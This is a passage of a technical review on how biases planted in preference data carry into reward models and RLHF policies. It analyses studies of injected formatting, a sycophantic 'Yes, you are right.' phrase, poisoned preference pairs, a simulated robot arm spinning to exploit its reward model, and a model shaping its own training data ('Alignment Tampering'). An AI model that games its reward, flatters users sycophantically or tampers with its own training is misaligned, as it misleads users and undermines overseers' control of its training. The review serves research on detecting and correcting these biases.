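Reversing labels to reach a target percentage can make the benchmark hard to define. In the earlier example of 1,000 mixed pairs, a coin flip placed the marker, and 300 labels were reversed so that the marked answer wins 800. Converting 80% to log-odds suggests a gap of 1.39. But if the original labels always followed quality, the marked answer wins all 500 pairs in which it is better and 300 of the 500 in which it is worse. To predict that a marked answer wins 60% of the time when it is worse, the reward model has to give the marker more weight than the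 difference in quality. If the quality difference adds three points to the reward, the marker has to add 3.4.

A team that wants a known benchmark can avoid this by generating the labels from the Bradley-Terry model itself. It needs a quality score for each answer, which could come from an existing reward model treated as the true standard. It adds 0.62 to the score of each marked answer and draws each label with the resulting probability. A reward model that learned these labels perfectly would have a gap of exactly 0.62 on matched pairs.

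### What optimisation adds

A reward model that accurately learns a mild bias from the labels can still produce a strongly biased policy. Under a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the optimal policy is found by multiplying the starting probability of each answer by exp(score / b), where b is the weight of the penalty, and then rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. Shapira et al. and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk both use this formula.

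If two answers differ only in the marker, their scores differ by the gap, so optimisation multiplies the odds of the marked answer against the plain one by

exp(gap / b)

The same factor applies to how often the marker appears overall, provided the starting policy uses it equally often in good and bad answers. Suppose the starting policy uses the marker in 20% of its answers, which is odds of 0.25. With a gap of 0.62 and b = 1, the odds rise by a factor of 1.86 to 0.46, and the marker appears in about 32% of answers. With b = 0.1 the factor is 488, and it appears in 99%. Starting from 20%, the rates for several gaps are:

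| Penalty weight b | Gap 0.12 | Gap 0.27 | Gap 0.62 | Gap 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 25% | 32% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 30% | 46% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 31% | 49% | 85% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 78% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Labels that favour the marker only 53% of the time produce a gap of 0.12, which more than doubles the marker's rate when the penalty b is 0.1. Because the rates depend on the penalty as much as on the bias, an experimenter can't tell from the policy's output alone whether the reward model amplified the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites earlier work in which RLHF dramatically amplified a slight preference for length in the data, but that finding doesn't by itself show that the amplification happened in the reward model.

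The table shows an ideal policy. Values of b aren't comparable between systems, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving b, so a given penalty is weaker for a reward model with widely spread scores. Optimisation also favours higher-quality responses, by the same rule. But if format is easier to change than content, as Zhang and colleagues argue, the marker may in practice spread faster than the formula implies.

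Best-of-n sampling has no penalty, and the size of the gap may not affect its results. If all the sampled answers are equally good and 20% have the marker, the highest-scoring answer has it whenever at least one of the n draws does. This happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with sixteen, whether the gap is 0.62 or 0.01. The size of the gap does matter when answers differ in quality. With two draws and a gap of 0.62, the highest-scoring answer has the marker 36% of the time if all answers are equally good, but only 23% if their other merits make the scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points.

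### From biased labels to a biased policy

Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of these results for sycophancy. Their feature is agreement with a false belief that the user has expressed, and a mixed pair contains one answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. They measure the bias in the labels with the mixed-pair bias statistic, which for the Bradley-Terry model is

B = average over mixed pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

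P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and the average is over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, drawn at random from the starting policy. The proof shows that if the raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers equals B, so the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive.

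Averaging log-odds instead of wins recovers the planted bias. In the example with a quality effect of 2, the log-odds are 2.62 in half the mixed pairs and −1.38 in the other half. Their average is 0.62, which corresponds to the planted 65%, whereas averaging wins gives 57%.

It is hard to calculate from ordinary preference data, however. Most pairs have a single label, and you can't tell from one label whether the chance of that outcome was 55% or 95%. An experimenter needs many raters per pair, or a model of their preferences, which may have the errors under study. An experiment with generated labels avoids this problem because the experimenter set the probabilities.

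B also includes any difference in quality between the two groups of answers. If raters ignore the marker but it sits on the better answer in 70% of mixed pairs, with a quality effect of 2, then B is 0.8. Including this difference suits Shapira and colleagues' question of whether optimisation will make agreement more common, but establishing whether raters like agreement for its own sake requires matched pairs.

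The proof also shows that, when optimisation is weak, a positive average reward gap on a prompt is enough to make the policy show more of the feature. The size of the increase depends on both the gap and how often the starting policy shows the feature. With a gap of 0.62 and b = 1, a feature that starts at 50% rises to 65%, while one that starts at 1% rises only to 1.8%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model has little sycophancy to amplify if it is confident in its own knowledge whatever the user believes.

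B can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time in nine tenths of the mixed pairs, but only 0.01% of the time in the remaining tenth, perhaps because agreeing there would be dangerous. The agreeing answer wins 63% of mixed pairs, but B is −0.16 because raters reject it so strongly in that last tenth. Careless errors make such extreme probabilities unlikely in real labels, so the example is mainly a warning against inferring the direction of a bias from a count of wins.

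The result weakens when raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires that log-odds add up across answers. Shapira and colleagues construct preferences over four possible answers to a prompt that break this rule. B is 0.32, yet the best-fitting reward model scores the agreeing answers 0.07 points lower on average. They also prove that the reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error of the fitted probabilities on mixed pairs and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If B is 0.62, δ is 0.1 and the average error is five percentage points, this lower bound is only 0.06. If δ is 0.05 instead, the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees that agreeing answers score higher.

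Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction. In another of their constructions, every agreeing answer has the same score, and a few correcting answers score much higher than the rest. Suppose all the agreeing answers score 1, while 99% of the correcting answers score 0 and 1% score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average score, and at b = 1 the odds of agreement rise by about 10%. At b = 0.5 the few high-scoring corrections outweigh the other answers, and the odds of agreement fall to about 3% of their starting value.

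Besides the idealised optimiser, all of this assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model that can represent any scoring rule. Shapira and colleagues do not model how training finds a solution, so their analysis does not account for a marker that is easier to learn than quality, or for leanings that the reward model inherited from pretraining.

Their experiments test the part of the argument about optimisation. For each prompt that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The average score favoured agreement on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When they ran best-of-n sampling with a separate policy, sycophancy rose with n on the prompts where the average score favoured agreement and fell on the others.

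This supports the prediction about direction, though differences in style may explain part of the gaps. Different instructions produced the two groups of answers, and the researchers didn't control for length or for how strongly the answers expressed emotion. They also used existing reward models rather than training new ones on labels with a known B, so only the proof supports the step from labels to reward. An injection experiment tests that step directly.

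### Why training may not reach the benchmark

Reward models are trained on limited data for a limited number of steps, often with a penalty on large weights. All three can affect how much of a bias the model learns, and a simple calculation shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose the marker adds w points to an answer's score, where w is a single weight, and training adds 0.005 · w² to the average loss. Between otherwise equal answers, the labels favour the one with the marker 65% of the time. If every training pair is a mixed pair, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.59, close to the benchmark of 0.62. If only 10% of pairs are mixed, the best gap falls to 0.43, and at 1% it falls to 0.12, because fewer pairs offset the same penalty.

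The gap also depends on how strongly the model's internal features respond to the marker. If the response is three times as strong, so that the same weight adds 3w points, the gap at 1% prevalence rises from 0.12 to 0.42. The penalty therefore shrinks the gap less when the marker is easier to detect. In this calculation the penalty can only shrink the gap, but it could amplify the gap if it also shrank the model's response to quality and the marker were positively correlated with quality in the data.

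The best evidence on this comes from image classification. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort images into two arbitrary classes and introduced a bias by inverting some of the images. At one bias level, they inverted 20% of the images in one class and 80% in the other, so that 80% of inverted images belonged to the second class. They varied the bias from no relation between inversion and class to a perfect one.

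The experiment inverted images but left the class labels correct. This is like adding a marker more often to better answers without reversing any preference labels. A network that recognised every image would not need the inversion, so any reliance on it was a substitute for recognising the class.

The networks amplified the bias at every intermediate level. Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks were accurate on images that followed the planted pattern and very inaccurate on images that broke it. It then declined as they learned to recognise the classes. The researchers suspected that inversion was easier to learn, so they swapped the roles and trained networks to predict inversion while the object in the image carried the bias. These networks dampened the bias early in training. The researchers also blended two images, one for the class and one for the biased feature,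 and varied how visible each was. The networks dampened the bias when the biased feature was faint and amplified it when that feature was more visible than the class.

The smallest and largest networks amplified the bias more than mid-sized ones. Hall and colleagues suggest that small networks rely on the easy feature because they can't extract the harder one, while large networks use both to make their predictions more confident. Medium-sized training sets led to more amplification than very small or large ones. Minimising amplification took more weight decay (a penalty on large weights) than maximising accuracy did, so tuning a model for accuracy alone won't minimise the bias.

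Part of this amplification may be the threshold effect. Hall and colleagues used a measure from *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021), which was designed to separate different kinds of amplification and account for how common each group is. As they applied it, the measure compares the share of a group that the model assigns to a class with the share in the labels, without considering the model's confidence. Suppose 80% of inverted images are labelled as the second class, and a network that can't yet recognise the objects gives each inverted image an 80% chance of belonging to that class. Its probabilities match the labels exactly, but it assigns all the inverted images to the second class, so the measure records amplification. The results are therefore strong evidence that easily detected features matter, but weaker evidence about how far a network's probabilities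 depart from the labels.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, used a stricter benchmark. They built artificial datasets with two features and controlled how reliably each feature indicates the label (its predictivity) and how easily a model can extract it from the input (its availability). They compared the trained network with the optimal classifier for the same data. The optimal classifier may use both features, so the network's reliance on a feature counts as bias only where it exceeds the optimal classifier's. The comparison uses the final choices of both the network and the optimal classifier, so a threshold can't create a difference by itself.

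When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks with only linear layers had comparatively little bias, and adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

Hermann and colleagues also derived this result for a very wide network with one hidden layer, using several approximations. Sensitivity to a feature doesn't depend on availability in the linear version, but in the nonlinear version it depends on availability multiplied by the strength of the feature's relation to the label. For example, a feature with strength 1 predicts the label correctly 84% of the time, and one with strength 1.5 does so 93% of the time. If the weaker feature is twice as available, its product is 2, compared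 with 1.5 for the stronger feature, so the network is more sensitive to the weaker one.

The effect also appeared in more natural images. In a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds, the type of bird predicted the label 99% of the time. As the researchers made the background more predictive, the networks lost more accuracy on birds against the wrong background than the optimal classifier did. Making the background less available, by enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour, reduced this drop in accuracy. Networks pretrained on a large image collection showed the same pattern, and they are closer to a reward model that starts from a pretrained language model.

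These findings suggest that a reward model will give a phrase more than the benchmark weight when the phrase predicts the same labels as quality, because a fixed phrase is easier to detect than correctness. They are weaker evidence about a phrase inserted by coin flip, which can't substitute for quality, so the model needs both to fit the labels.

Later theory supports the role of training choices but measures a different kind of amplification. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) analyses ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights, on data from two groups. It defines amplification as a larger difference in error between the groups when one model is trained on both than when a separate model is trained on each. This can happen even when the groups are the same size, and there may be a best penalty or training time for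 avoiding it. A reward model could meet this definition without giving a marker too many points, so the theory doesn't predict the size of a planted bias. The paper also cautions that some mechanisms may differ in nonlinear networks.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that strengthening the correlation between a shortcut and the true label also raised the shortcut's measured availability. If reward models behave similarly, raising a marker's consistency from 55% to 80% would move the benchmark from 0.20 to 1.39 and also make the marker easier to learn. The gap might then fall short of the benchmark at low consistency and exceed it at high consistency, so an experiment at a single consistency level couldn't establish whether a reward model generally amplifies or attenuates the bias.

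## Experiments that plant a phrase or a format in the training pairs

Researchers studied misleading features in the training data of simulated robots before they planted any in text. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on pairs of recorded movements, which they labelled using the known true reward for each task. In the Reacher task, a jointed arm must bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends only on the distance to the target and a penalty for large actions, but the reward model also received the joint angles and angular velocities.

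After training on 52,326 preferences, the reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly. A policy trained on this model succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. Fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy got a high score from the reward model by spinning faster than the arms in that data. The arm's performance improved almost linearly as the researchers removed the irrelevant inputs step by step.

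In another task, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon. Nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front, so the reward model learned to give higher reward for moving the spoon further in that direction, even behind the patient's head. Removing irrelevant inputs didn't help, because the true reward does depend on the misleading input, the spoon's position.

Tien and colleagues varied the reward model's inputs, so their experiments have no planted bias of known size. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) set a rate in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where the goal in three of six grid-world tasks followed a misleading pattern with 90% probability during training. For example, an agent has to pick up a key, and most keys are yellow in training but can be any colour in the test.

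Results in these tasks varied widely between training runs. In a task where the misleading cue was a glass of water that stops rippling when the agent stands still, standard preference learning earned an average return of 8.7 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 12.8. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the differences between methods to how many of the five seeds produced a reward model that rewarded the cue instead of the goal. If reward models for text behave similarly, an experiment with one run per dose could easily miss a bias or overstate it.

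### A few hundred pairs that favour bold text or lists

Zhang and colleagues planted formats in the training data of a language reward model. Their base set was 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, filtered as described earlier. To make the planted pairs, they collected seven chat models' answers to prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They picked answers that contained bold text or a list, made a copy of each without the format, and labelled the original as preferred.

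They then trained Llama-3-8B-it on the mixture for one pass through the data and measured the win rate on 200 matched pairs for each format. The paper gives the doses only as percentages, and the pair counts here come from applying those percentages to the 71,600 pairs:

| Dose | Planted pairs (approximate) | Win rate, bold planted | Win rate, lists planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
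| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | not reported | 79.5% |

The counts in the table could be too high, because the 71,600 pairs may include ones that the researchers deleted for containing a format. In a later experiment, deleting both formats removed 57% of the pairs, so the true counts may be less than half of those listed.

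Either way, the reward model needed very few planted examples. Training took about 560 steps of 128 pairs each, so at the lowest dose fewer than one step in five included a planted pair. But as explained earlier, a pair whose answers differ only in format has an unusually strong effect.

For lists, about 100 pairs raised the win rate by 20 points, and ten times as many added only another eight. For bold text, 100 pairs made little difference, and most of the increase came between 250 and 500 pairs. Lists could be easier to learn from few examples because removing a list may change more of the text than removing a few asterisks, but the experiment didn't test this.

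The small increases for bold are weak evidence. With 200 matched pairs, the standard error near 60% is about 3.5 points, so the rise from 57.5% to 61% could be chance. The rise to 66% at the 0.35% dose is also doubtful because results differ between runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained on similarly filtered data for their deletion experiment, the win rate for bold was 49.0%, which is 8.5 points below the unmodified run in the table. The rise from the unmodified run to 66% is the same size. The increase to 88% for bold and the first increase for lists are too large to explain this way.

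The researchers also planted both formats together, using 0.70% bold pairs and 1.40% list pairs because they had noticed that bold tends to dominate when the two are equally common. The win rates were 83.0% for bold and 80.0% for lists, close to the results for each format alone, so planting one format did not clearly weaken the other.

The reward model learned a rule without exceptions from a small number of examples. The format won every planted pair, and the researchers had deleted the other pairs that contained it, so the training data had no example in which the format lost. The figure in the paper's summary, that less than 1% of biased data can inject a significant bias, measures only how common the biased pairs were. The results therefore don't show a slight bias in the data becoming a strong one in the reward model, because the bias in the data was already strong.

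If the researchers had planted a weak bias, with 500 bold pairs in which the bold answer won 55% of the time, it would have won 275 pairs and lost 225. That margin of 50 pairs is half the margin in their smallest dose. A reward model that copied this bias faithfully would score the bold answer 0.20 higher than the other answer. The published experiment doesn't show whether the reward model would have learned a gap of 0.20, a larger one or none at all.

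Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the original data, without planting anything or deleting the pairs that contained formats. Its win rates were 89.0% for bold and 92.5% for lists. About 500 unanimous bold pairs produced roughly the same win rate as the original data. A thousand list pairs produced a win rate 13 points lower than the original data did, although the preference for lists in that data surely had exceptions. Lists are common in UltraFeedback, so the original data probably had many more pairs in which a list could matter, and in some of them the answer with the list may also have been better.

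The planted pairs and the matched pairs came from the same procedure, prompt source and seven chat models. A high win rate therefore shows that the reward model learned the planted preference for answers of that kind, but not how strongly the preference carries over to other kinds, such as long technical answers or answers in other languages.

It is unclear whether anyone has independently repeated the experiment. Li and colleagues state that they follow the same injection protocol, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. But the win rates they report for a standard reward model, 89.0% and 92.5%, are exactly those that Zhang and colleagues report for unfiltered data with nothing planted. The planted mixture originally gave 83.0% and 80.0%. A new model trained on that mixture would be very unlikely to match the unfiltered figures to the first decimal place on both formats. Li and colleagues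 may have reused the earlier figures for comparison, so their results shouldn't count as a second confirmation. No other rerun of the dose series appears to have been published. Studies of poisoned preference data also vary the number of planted pairs. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), for example, the planted pairs favour answers that mention a chosen entity.

### What the planted formats did to policies

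Zhang and colleagues then used their reward models to train policies. Their offline experiment started from Llama-3-8B-it. They sampled five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and used the best and worst answers as a pair for DPO. They did this with each of four reward models: the unmodified one, one trained with 1.40% bold pairs, one trained with 1.40% list pairs, and one trained with both formats. The dose table has no win rate for the 1.40% bold model, so its bias is unknown.

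All four policies used more bold text and more lists than Llama-3-8B-it, which already used both often. The increase was larger for planted formats. It also occurred in the policy trained with the unmodified reward model, which had win rates of only 57.5% and 51.0%. This fits the point that optimisation can spread a feature even when the reward model prefers it only slightly. But the formatted answers may also have been better in other ways, since the reward model compared ordinary answers, which differed in more than format.

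A second experiment started from a policy that used the formats less, Llama-3-8B-SFT, and used the reward model with both formats planted. It compared three training methods. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts at once, with answers from the starting policy. Iterative DPO split the same prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and in each round the current policy wrote new answers for the reward model to rank. PPO also trained on answers that the policy wrote during training. The table shows how often the resulting policies used each format. The last column is the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model.

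| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Iterative DPO had the largest effect on both formats. After its first round, with 20,000 pairs, the policy was about as biased as the offline policy trained on 60,000. More data from the starting policy therefore seems to add little bias, while new answers from the current policy add a lot. A policy that has begun to use bold text writes more answers with bold in the next round, which gives the reward model more chances to reward it. PPO used bold far more often than offline DPO but used lists only two points more often, a difference that could be due to chance with the benchmark's 805 prompts.

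Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of lists by about 3.4, although the reward model had similar win rates for the two. In the idealised formula from the previous section, this factor depends on the score gap. The reward model may therefore have given bold a larger bonus, since a win rate doesn't measure the size of a bonus. Another possible reason is that many prompts have no natural place for a list, while bold fits almost anywhere. The factor for bold is also imprecise because the starting policy used bold in only about three of the 805 answers.

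The benchmark scores rose along with the formats, so the policies may also have improved in substance. But GPT-4 judges AlpacaEval, and Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version of an answer with a win rate of 89.5%, so some of the gain may come from the formatting.

It is also unclear how much of the formatting came from the planted pairs. For reference, the researchers list two policies by other groups, both trained with reward models that had no planted pairs in their data. One used bold in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other used bold in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Their reward models were trained on more preference data, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, these ordinary reward models led to about as much formatting as the one trained on planted pairs. To isolate the effect of the planted pairs, a team would need to train the same starting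 policy in the same way with the unmodified reward model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, again with Llama-3-8B-it. With the reward model that had both formats planted in its training pairs, the share of selected answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n increased, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The unmodified reward model also selected more formatted answers as n increased, but the reward models trained on planted formats typically selected more.

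These increases are small compared with what a format bonus could do if nothing else mattered. If every answer had a 42.8% chance of containing bold, independently of the prompt, a reward model that always chose a bold answer when one was available would choose one 67% of the time with n = 2. The actual share stayed near 52%. Either other differences between the answers usually outweighed the format, or the policy tends to format all its answers to a prompt or none of them, which gives the reward model few chances to choose between bold and plain answers. In both cases, a win rate of 83% on matched pairs leads to only a modest change in the answers users would see.

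### A phrase that usually goes with the right answer

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang and colleagues adapted question-answering prompts from earlier research on sycophancy. In each prompt, the user asks a question, suggests an answer and adds that they are not sure. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer with 80% probability, and otherwise to the start of the rejected answer. The dataset has 1,727 examples, so the phrase began about 1,380 preferred answers and about 345 rejected ones.

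Every planted pair is a mixed pair, the consistency is 80%, and the labels are unchanged. If a reward model could always identify the better answer without the phrase, its gap could be zero, which is the ideal result. A model that couldn't distinguish the answers by quality at all would learn a gap of 1.39 points. Ordinary training could produce any gap in between.

Wang and colleagues measured the phrase in the policy's answers and did not report this gap. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the preferred answers and a larger public dataset, HH-RLHF. They then trained a reward model, used PPO to train the policy for two epochs, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With a standard reward model, the phrase appeared in all 50 answers for 92.67% of the test prompts.

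They compared this with two corrected reward models. Both are trained with a penalty that increases with the difference between the score distributions of answers with and without the phrase. The unconditional version compares all answers with the phrase to all answers without it. The conditional version compares them separately among preferred answers and among rejected ones. All 50 answers contained the phrase on 62.64% of prompts with the unconditional version and on 19.78% with the conditional version. All three figures are averages over three PPO runs.

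The conditional version may have done better because of how the researchers planted the phrase. The phrase was usually on the preferred answer, so even a reward model that scored only quality would give higher average scores to answers with the phrase. The unconditional penalty treats this difference as bias and reduces it, which also makes it harder for the model to learn quality. The conditional penalty compares preferred answers with other preferred answers, which removes most of the difference in quality.

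The 92.67% is hard to interpret because Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the policy on preferred answers, 80% of which began with the phrase, before PPO started. They acknowledge that this fine-tuned model tends to produce the phrase by default, but their results table has no figure for the policy before PPO. The standard reward model may have strengthened an existing habit, and the corrected reward models may have left it unchanged or reduced it.

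By a rough calculation, the reward model needed to favour the phrase only slightly. Suppose the fine-tuned policy used the phrase in 80% of its answers to every prompt. Almost no prompts would then have the phrase in all 50 answers, so PPO must have increased its use. For 92.67% of prompts to have it in all 50, the policy would have to use it in about 99.8% of answers. Under the idealised formula, with the starting KL penalty of 0.01 that Wang and colleagues report, a score gap of about 0.05 between answers with and without the phrase would cause that increase. Real PPO training stops long before it reaches the ideal policy, so the actual gap was probably larger. But the result doesn't show whether the reward model exaggerated the planted preference or learned only a small part of it.

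The test measure may also make the corrected reward models look better than they are. It counts only prompts on which all 50 answers contained the phrase, so a policy that uses the phrase in 49 of 50 answers to every prompt scores zero. The conditional model's policy scored 19.78%. If it was equally likely to use the phrase on every prompt, about 97% of its answers contained it. If it always used the phrase on some prompts and never on the others, the share was about 20%. The average share of answers with the phrase, which could be calculated from the same 50 samples, would show how often the policy used it. The ranking of the three reward models is probably right, since the gaps are large, but the size of the improvement is unclear.

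Another problem is that in the template printed in the paper, the user suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is a true reply. The researchers present the experiment as a test of sycophancy, which they define as agreement regardless of the truth, but with this template the policy never gets a false claim to agree with. A test of sycophancy would need prompts in which the user is wrong.

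With this template, the rejected answers that contain the phrase (20% of pairs) presumably tell the user they are right and then give a different answer. A reward model could learn to mark such answers down for contradicting themselves, which is sensible but unrelated to the planted bias. If the printed template is a mistake and the prompts actually contained wrong suggestions, the phrase usually appeared with a correct answer that contradicted it, and the problem is reversed. Either way, the result is best understood as evidence about a fixed opening phrase.

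The experiment tested only one consistency level, 80%, and had no control run in which the phrase appeared equally often in the preferred and rejected answers. It therefore doesn't show how the result depends on the consistency level, or how much the phrase would have spread if the labels had not favoured it.

### Topics that predict the sentiment of a review

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the planted feature was in the prompt. They used reviews labelled with the topics they mention: price, service and food for Yelp; music, acting and comedy for the film site IMDB; and size, colour and style for Amazon's shoe listings. They filtered each dataset so that every positive review was about one chosen topic, such as food in the Yelp data.

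Each review became a preference pair by asking for a classification as positive or negative, with the correct label preferred and the wrong label rejected. Both answers follow the same review, so a bonus for mentioning food would apply to both and cancel out. A biased reward model has to learn a combination, such as a higher score for "positive" when the review mentions food. Because the filtering left no positive Yelp reviews that weren't about food, the model can also learn to score "negative" higher when the review doesn't mention food.

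The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the correct answers from each filtered dataset, trained the reward models, and then trained the policies with PPO. They measured accuracy on reviews with and without each topic. They also measured bias with a score that is positive when the policy leans towards "positive" for reviews that mention the topic, negative when it leans the other way, and zero when the topic makes no difference. These are the bias scores for the standard reward model and the two corrected ones:

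| Dataset and topic | Standard | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, price | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Yelp, service | −15.54 | −0.61 | −3.56 |
| Yelp, food | 7.31 | 0.71 | −0.86 |
| IMDB, music | 13.49 | 2.86 | 9.52 |
| IMDB, acting | −20.94 | −7.68 | −13.24 |
| IMDB, comedy | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
| Amazon, size | −4.05 | −2.37 | −1.58 |
| Amazon, colour | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 |
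| Amazon, style | −10.16 | −0.70 | −1.49 |

Both corrections moved every score closer to zero, and the conditional one usually moved it further. It is much less clear that the planted link caused the biases in the first column. On Yelp, the researchers tied food to positive reviews, but food has the smallest bias of the three topics. The bias for price is more than twice as large, and the bias for service is negative. Filtering out most positive reviews about service could explain its negative score, but by the same reasoning the score for price should be negative too. The paper doesn't name the topic it tied to positive reviews for IMDB or Amazon, so readers can't check the direction there.

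As in the phrase experiment, the policy had learned from the planted data before PPO began, and the results don't include measurements of it at that stage. There is also no run on the unfiltered reviews, so some of the bias could come from the pretrained model, which may associate "comedy" with a good time whatever the training data contains.

The accuracy figures suggest that a bias was not the only factor. The policy trained with the standard reward model classified 59% to 79% of Yelp reviews correctly, depending on the topic. For Amazon reviews that didn't mention style, it got only 38% right, below the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced set. The conditional correction raised accuracy on Yelp to between 97% and 99%. On IMDB, accuracy was between 70% and 78% with the standard reward model. The conditional correction lowered it to between 55% and 69%, while the unconditional correction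 raised it to between 85% and 90%.

Removing a topic bias cannot explain all of these changes, because they are too large and uneven. A policy with 38% accuracy may have failed to learn the task, and its bias score would then be weak evidence of what the reward model learned from the labels. The Yelp results are the strongest evidence for the correction, since bias fell and accuracy rose on all three topics. The IMDB results show that a policy can have a lower bias score while its accuracy is close to chance.

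### Length

Researchers discuss length more often than any other bias, but there appears to be no published experiment that plants a length bias at set rates, for example by marking the longer answer as preferred in 55%, 65% or 80% of pairs. Wang and colleagues test their correction on length, but they use an existing preference dataset and plant nothing in it.

The closest work is *A Long Way to Go* (2023), which examines reward models trained on natural preference data. The models still preferred longer answers after the researchers balanced the data by length. To find out why, the researchers recorded the reward margin between the preferred and rejected answers in each training pair, starting from the second epoch. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one in each group.

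In the pairs that the reward model got right with the most confidence, the answer labeled as preferred was usually the longer one. In the pairs that it got wrong with the most confidence, the labeled answer was usually the shorter one, so the model had scored the longer answer higher. The researchers suggest that reward models may rely too much on a small set of easy examples in which length predicts the label, and so struggle to learn deeper features.

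This is similar to the result with the planted lists, where about 100 easy pairs had a large effect, but the evidence is weaker because nobody controlled why the longer answers won. Balancing makes longer answers win and lose equally often, but the wins may still be clearer cases than the losses. A long answer that wins because it is much more complete could teach the reward model more about length than a long answer that loses narrowly. The pretrained model might also have favoured longer answers from the start. Planting a length rule by relabelling the same pairs at several rates would help separate these explanations.

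## Experiments in which a harmless word goes along with better answers

In the earlier experiments, researchers gave a marker its advantage by editing answers or adding pairs. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) instead changed the language model that writes the answers, so that answers mentioning "AI" tended to be helpful and safe and answers without the word tended to be worse. A judge then ranked the answers on their merits. Nobody mislabelled anything, but the reward model still learned to favour the word.

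The title refers to the influence a language model has on its own training when developers build the preference data from its answers. This influence can arise without intent if the model's better answers share a habit.

### How fair labels produced a biased reward model

Hahm and colleagues took 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF and sampled four answers to each from the adjusted model. GPT-4.1 ranked the four by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the top and bottom answers became a preference pair. To check the labels, they recruited 20 people, who each chose the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts. After dropping seven unusable responses, they had human labels for 993 prompts.

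| Answers in the pair that contain "AI" | GPT-4.1's labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected answer | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

In GPT-4.1's labels, the word has a prevalence of 41.3% and a consistency of 99.7%. It was in the preferred answer of about 2,110 mixed pairs and in the rejected answer of about six. In the human labels, its consistency is 96.5%. People and GPT-4.1 often disagreed about which answer was best, choosing the same one in 54% of prompts, where guessing would give 25%. But both sets of labels strongly favour the word, so the imbalance isn't specific to GPT-4.1.

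GPT-4.1 did not favour the word itself in a direct test, although these counts alone would probably suggest that the raters like answers about AI. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content that differed mainly in whether they used the word, and it preferred the version without the word in 79.4% of cases. The human raters did not take this test, so the evidence covers only GPT-4.1.

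The researchers then trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's labels and tested it on matched pairs for 1,000 new prompts. The version with the word scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. The reward implied by DPO was higher for that version in 74.4% of pairs.

The judge and the reward model therefore have opposite preferences about the word, although the reward model learned only from the judge's labels. Suppose better content adds 3 to an answer's log-odds of winning and the judge's dislike of the word subtracts 0.5. If the word always appears in the better answer, that answer wins with log-odds of 2.5, or 92% of the time. A reward model that can't fully detect the difference in content will give some of the credit to the word. The data then has a bias that the judge doesn't have, so testing the judge on matched pairs would not reveal it.

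Matched answers scored 5.84 on average with the word and 5.23 without it, a gap of 0.61 points. That is about a tenth of the gap of about 5.8 that a reward model would have learned from these labels if it couldn't detect quality at all. But GPT-4.1 preferred answers without the word, so the bias looks larger compared with a model that had learned only GPT-4.1's preferences, which would have a negative gap.

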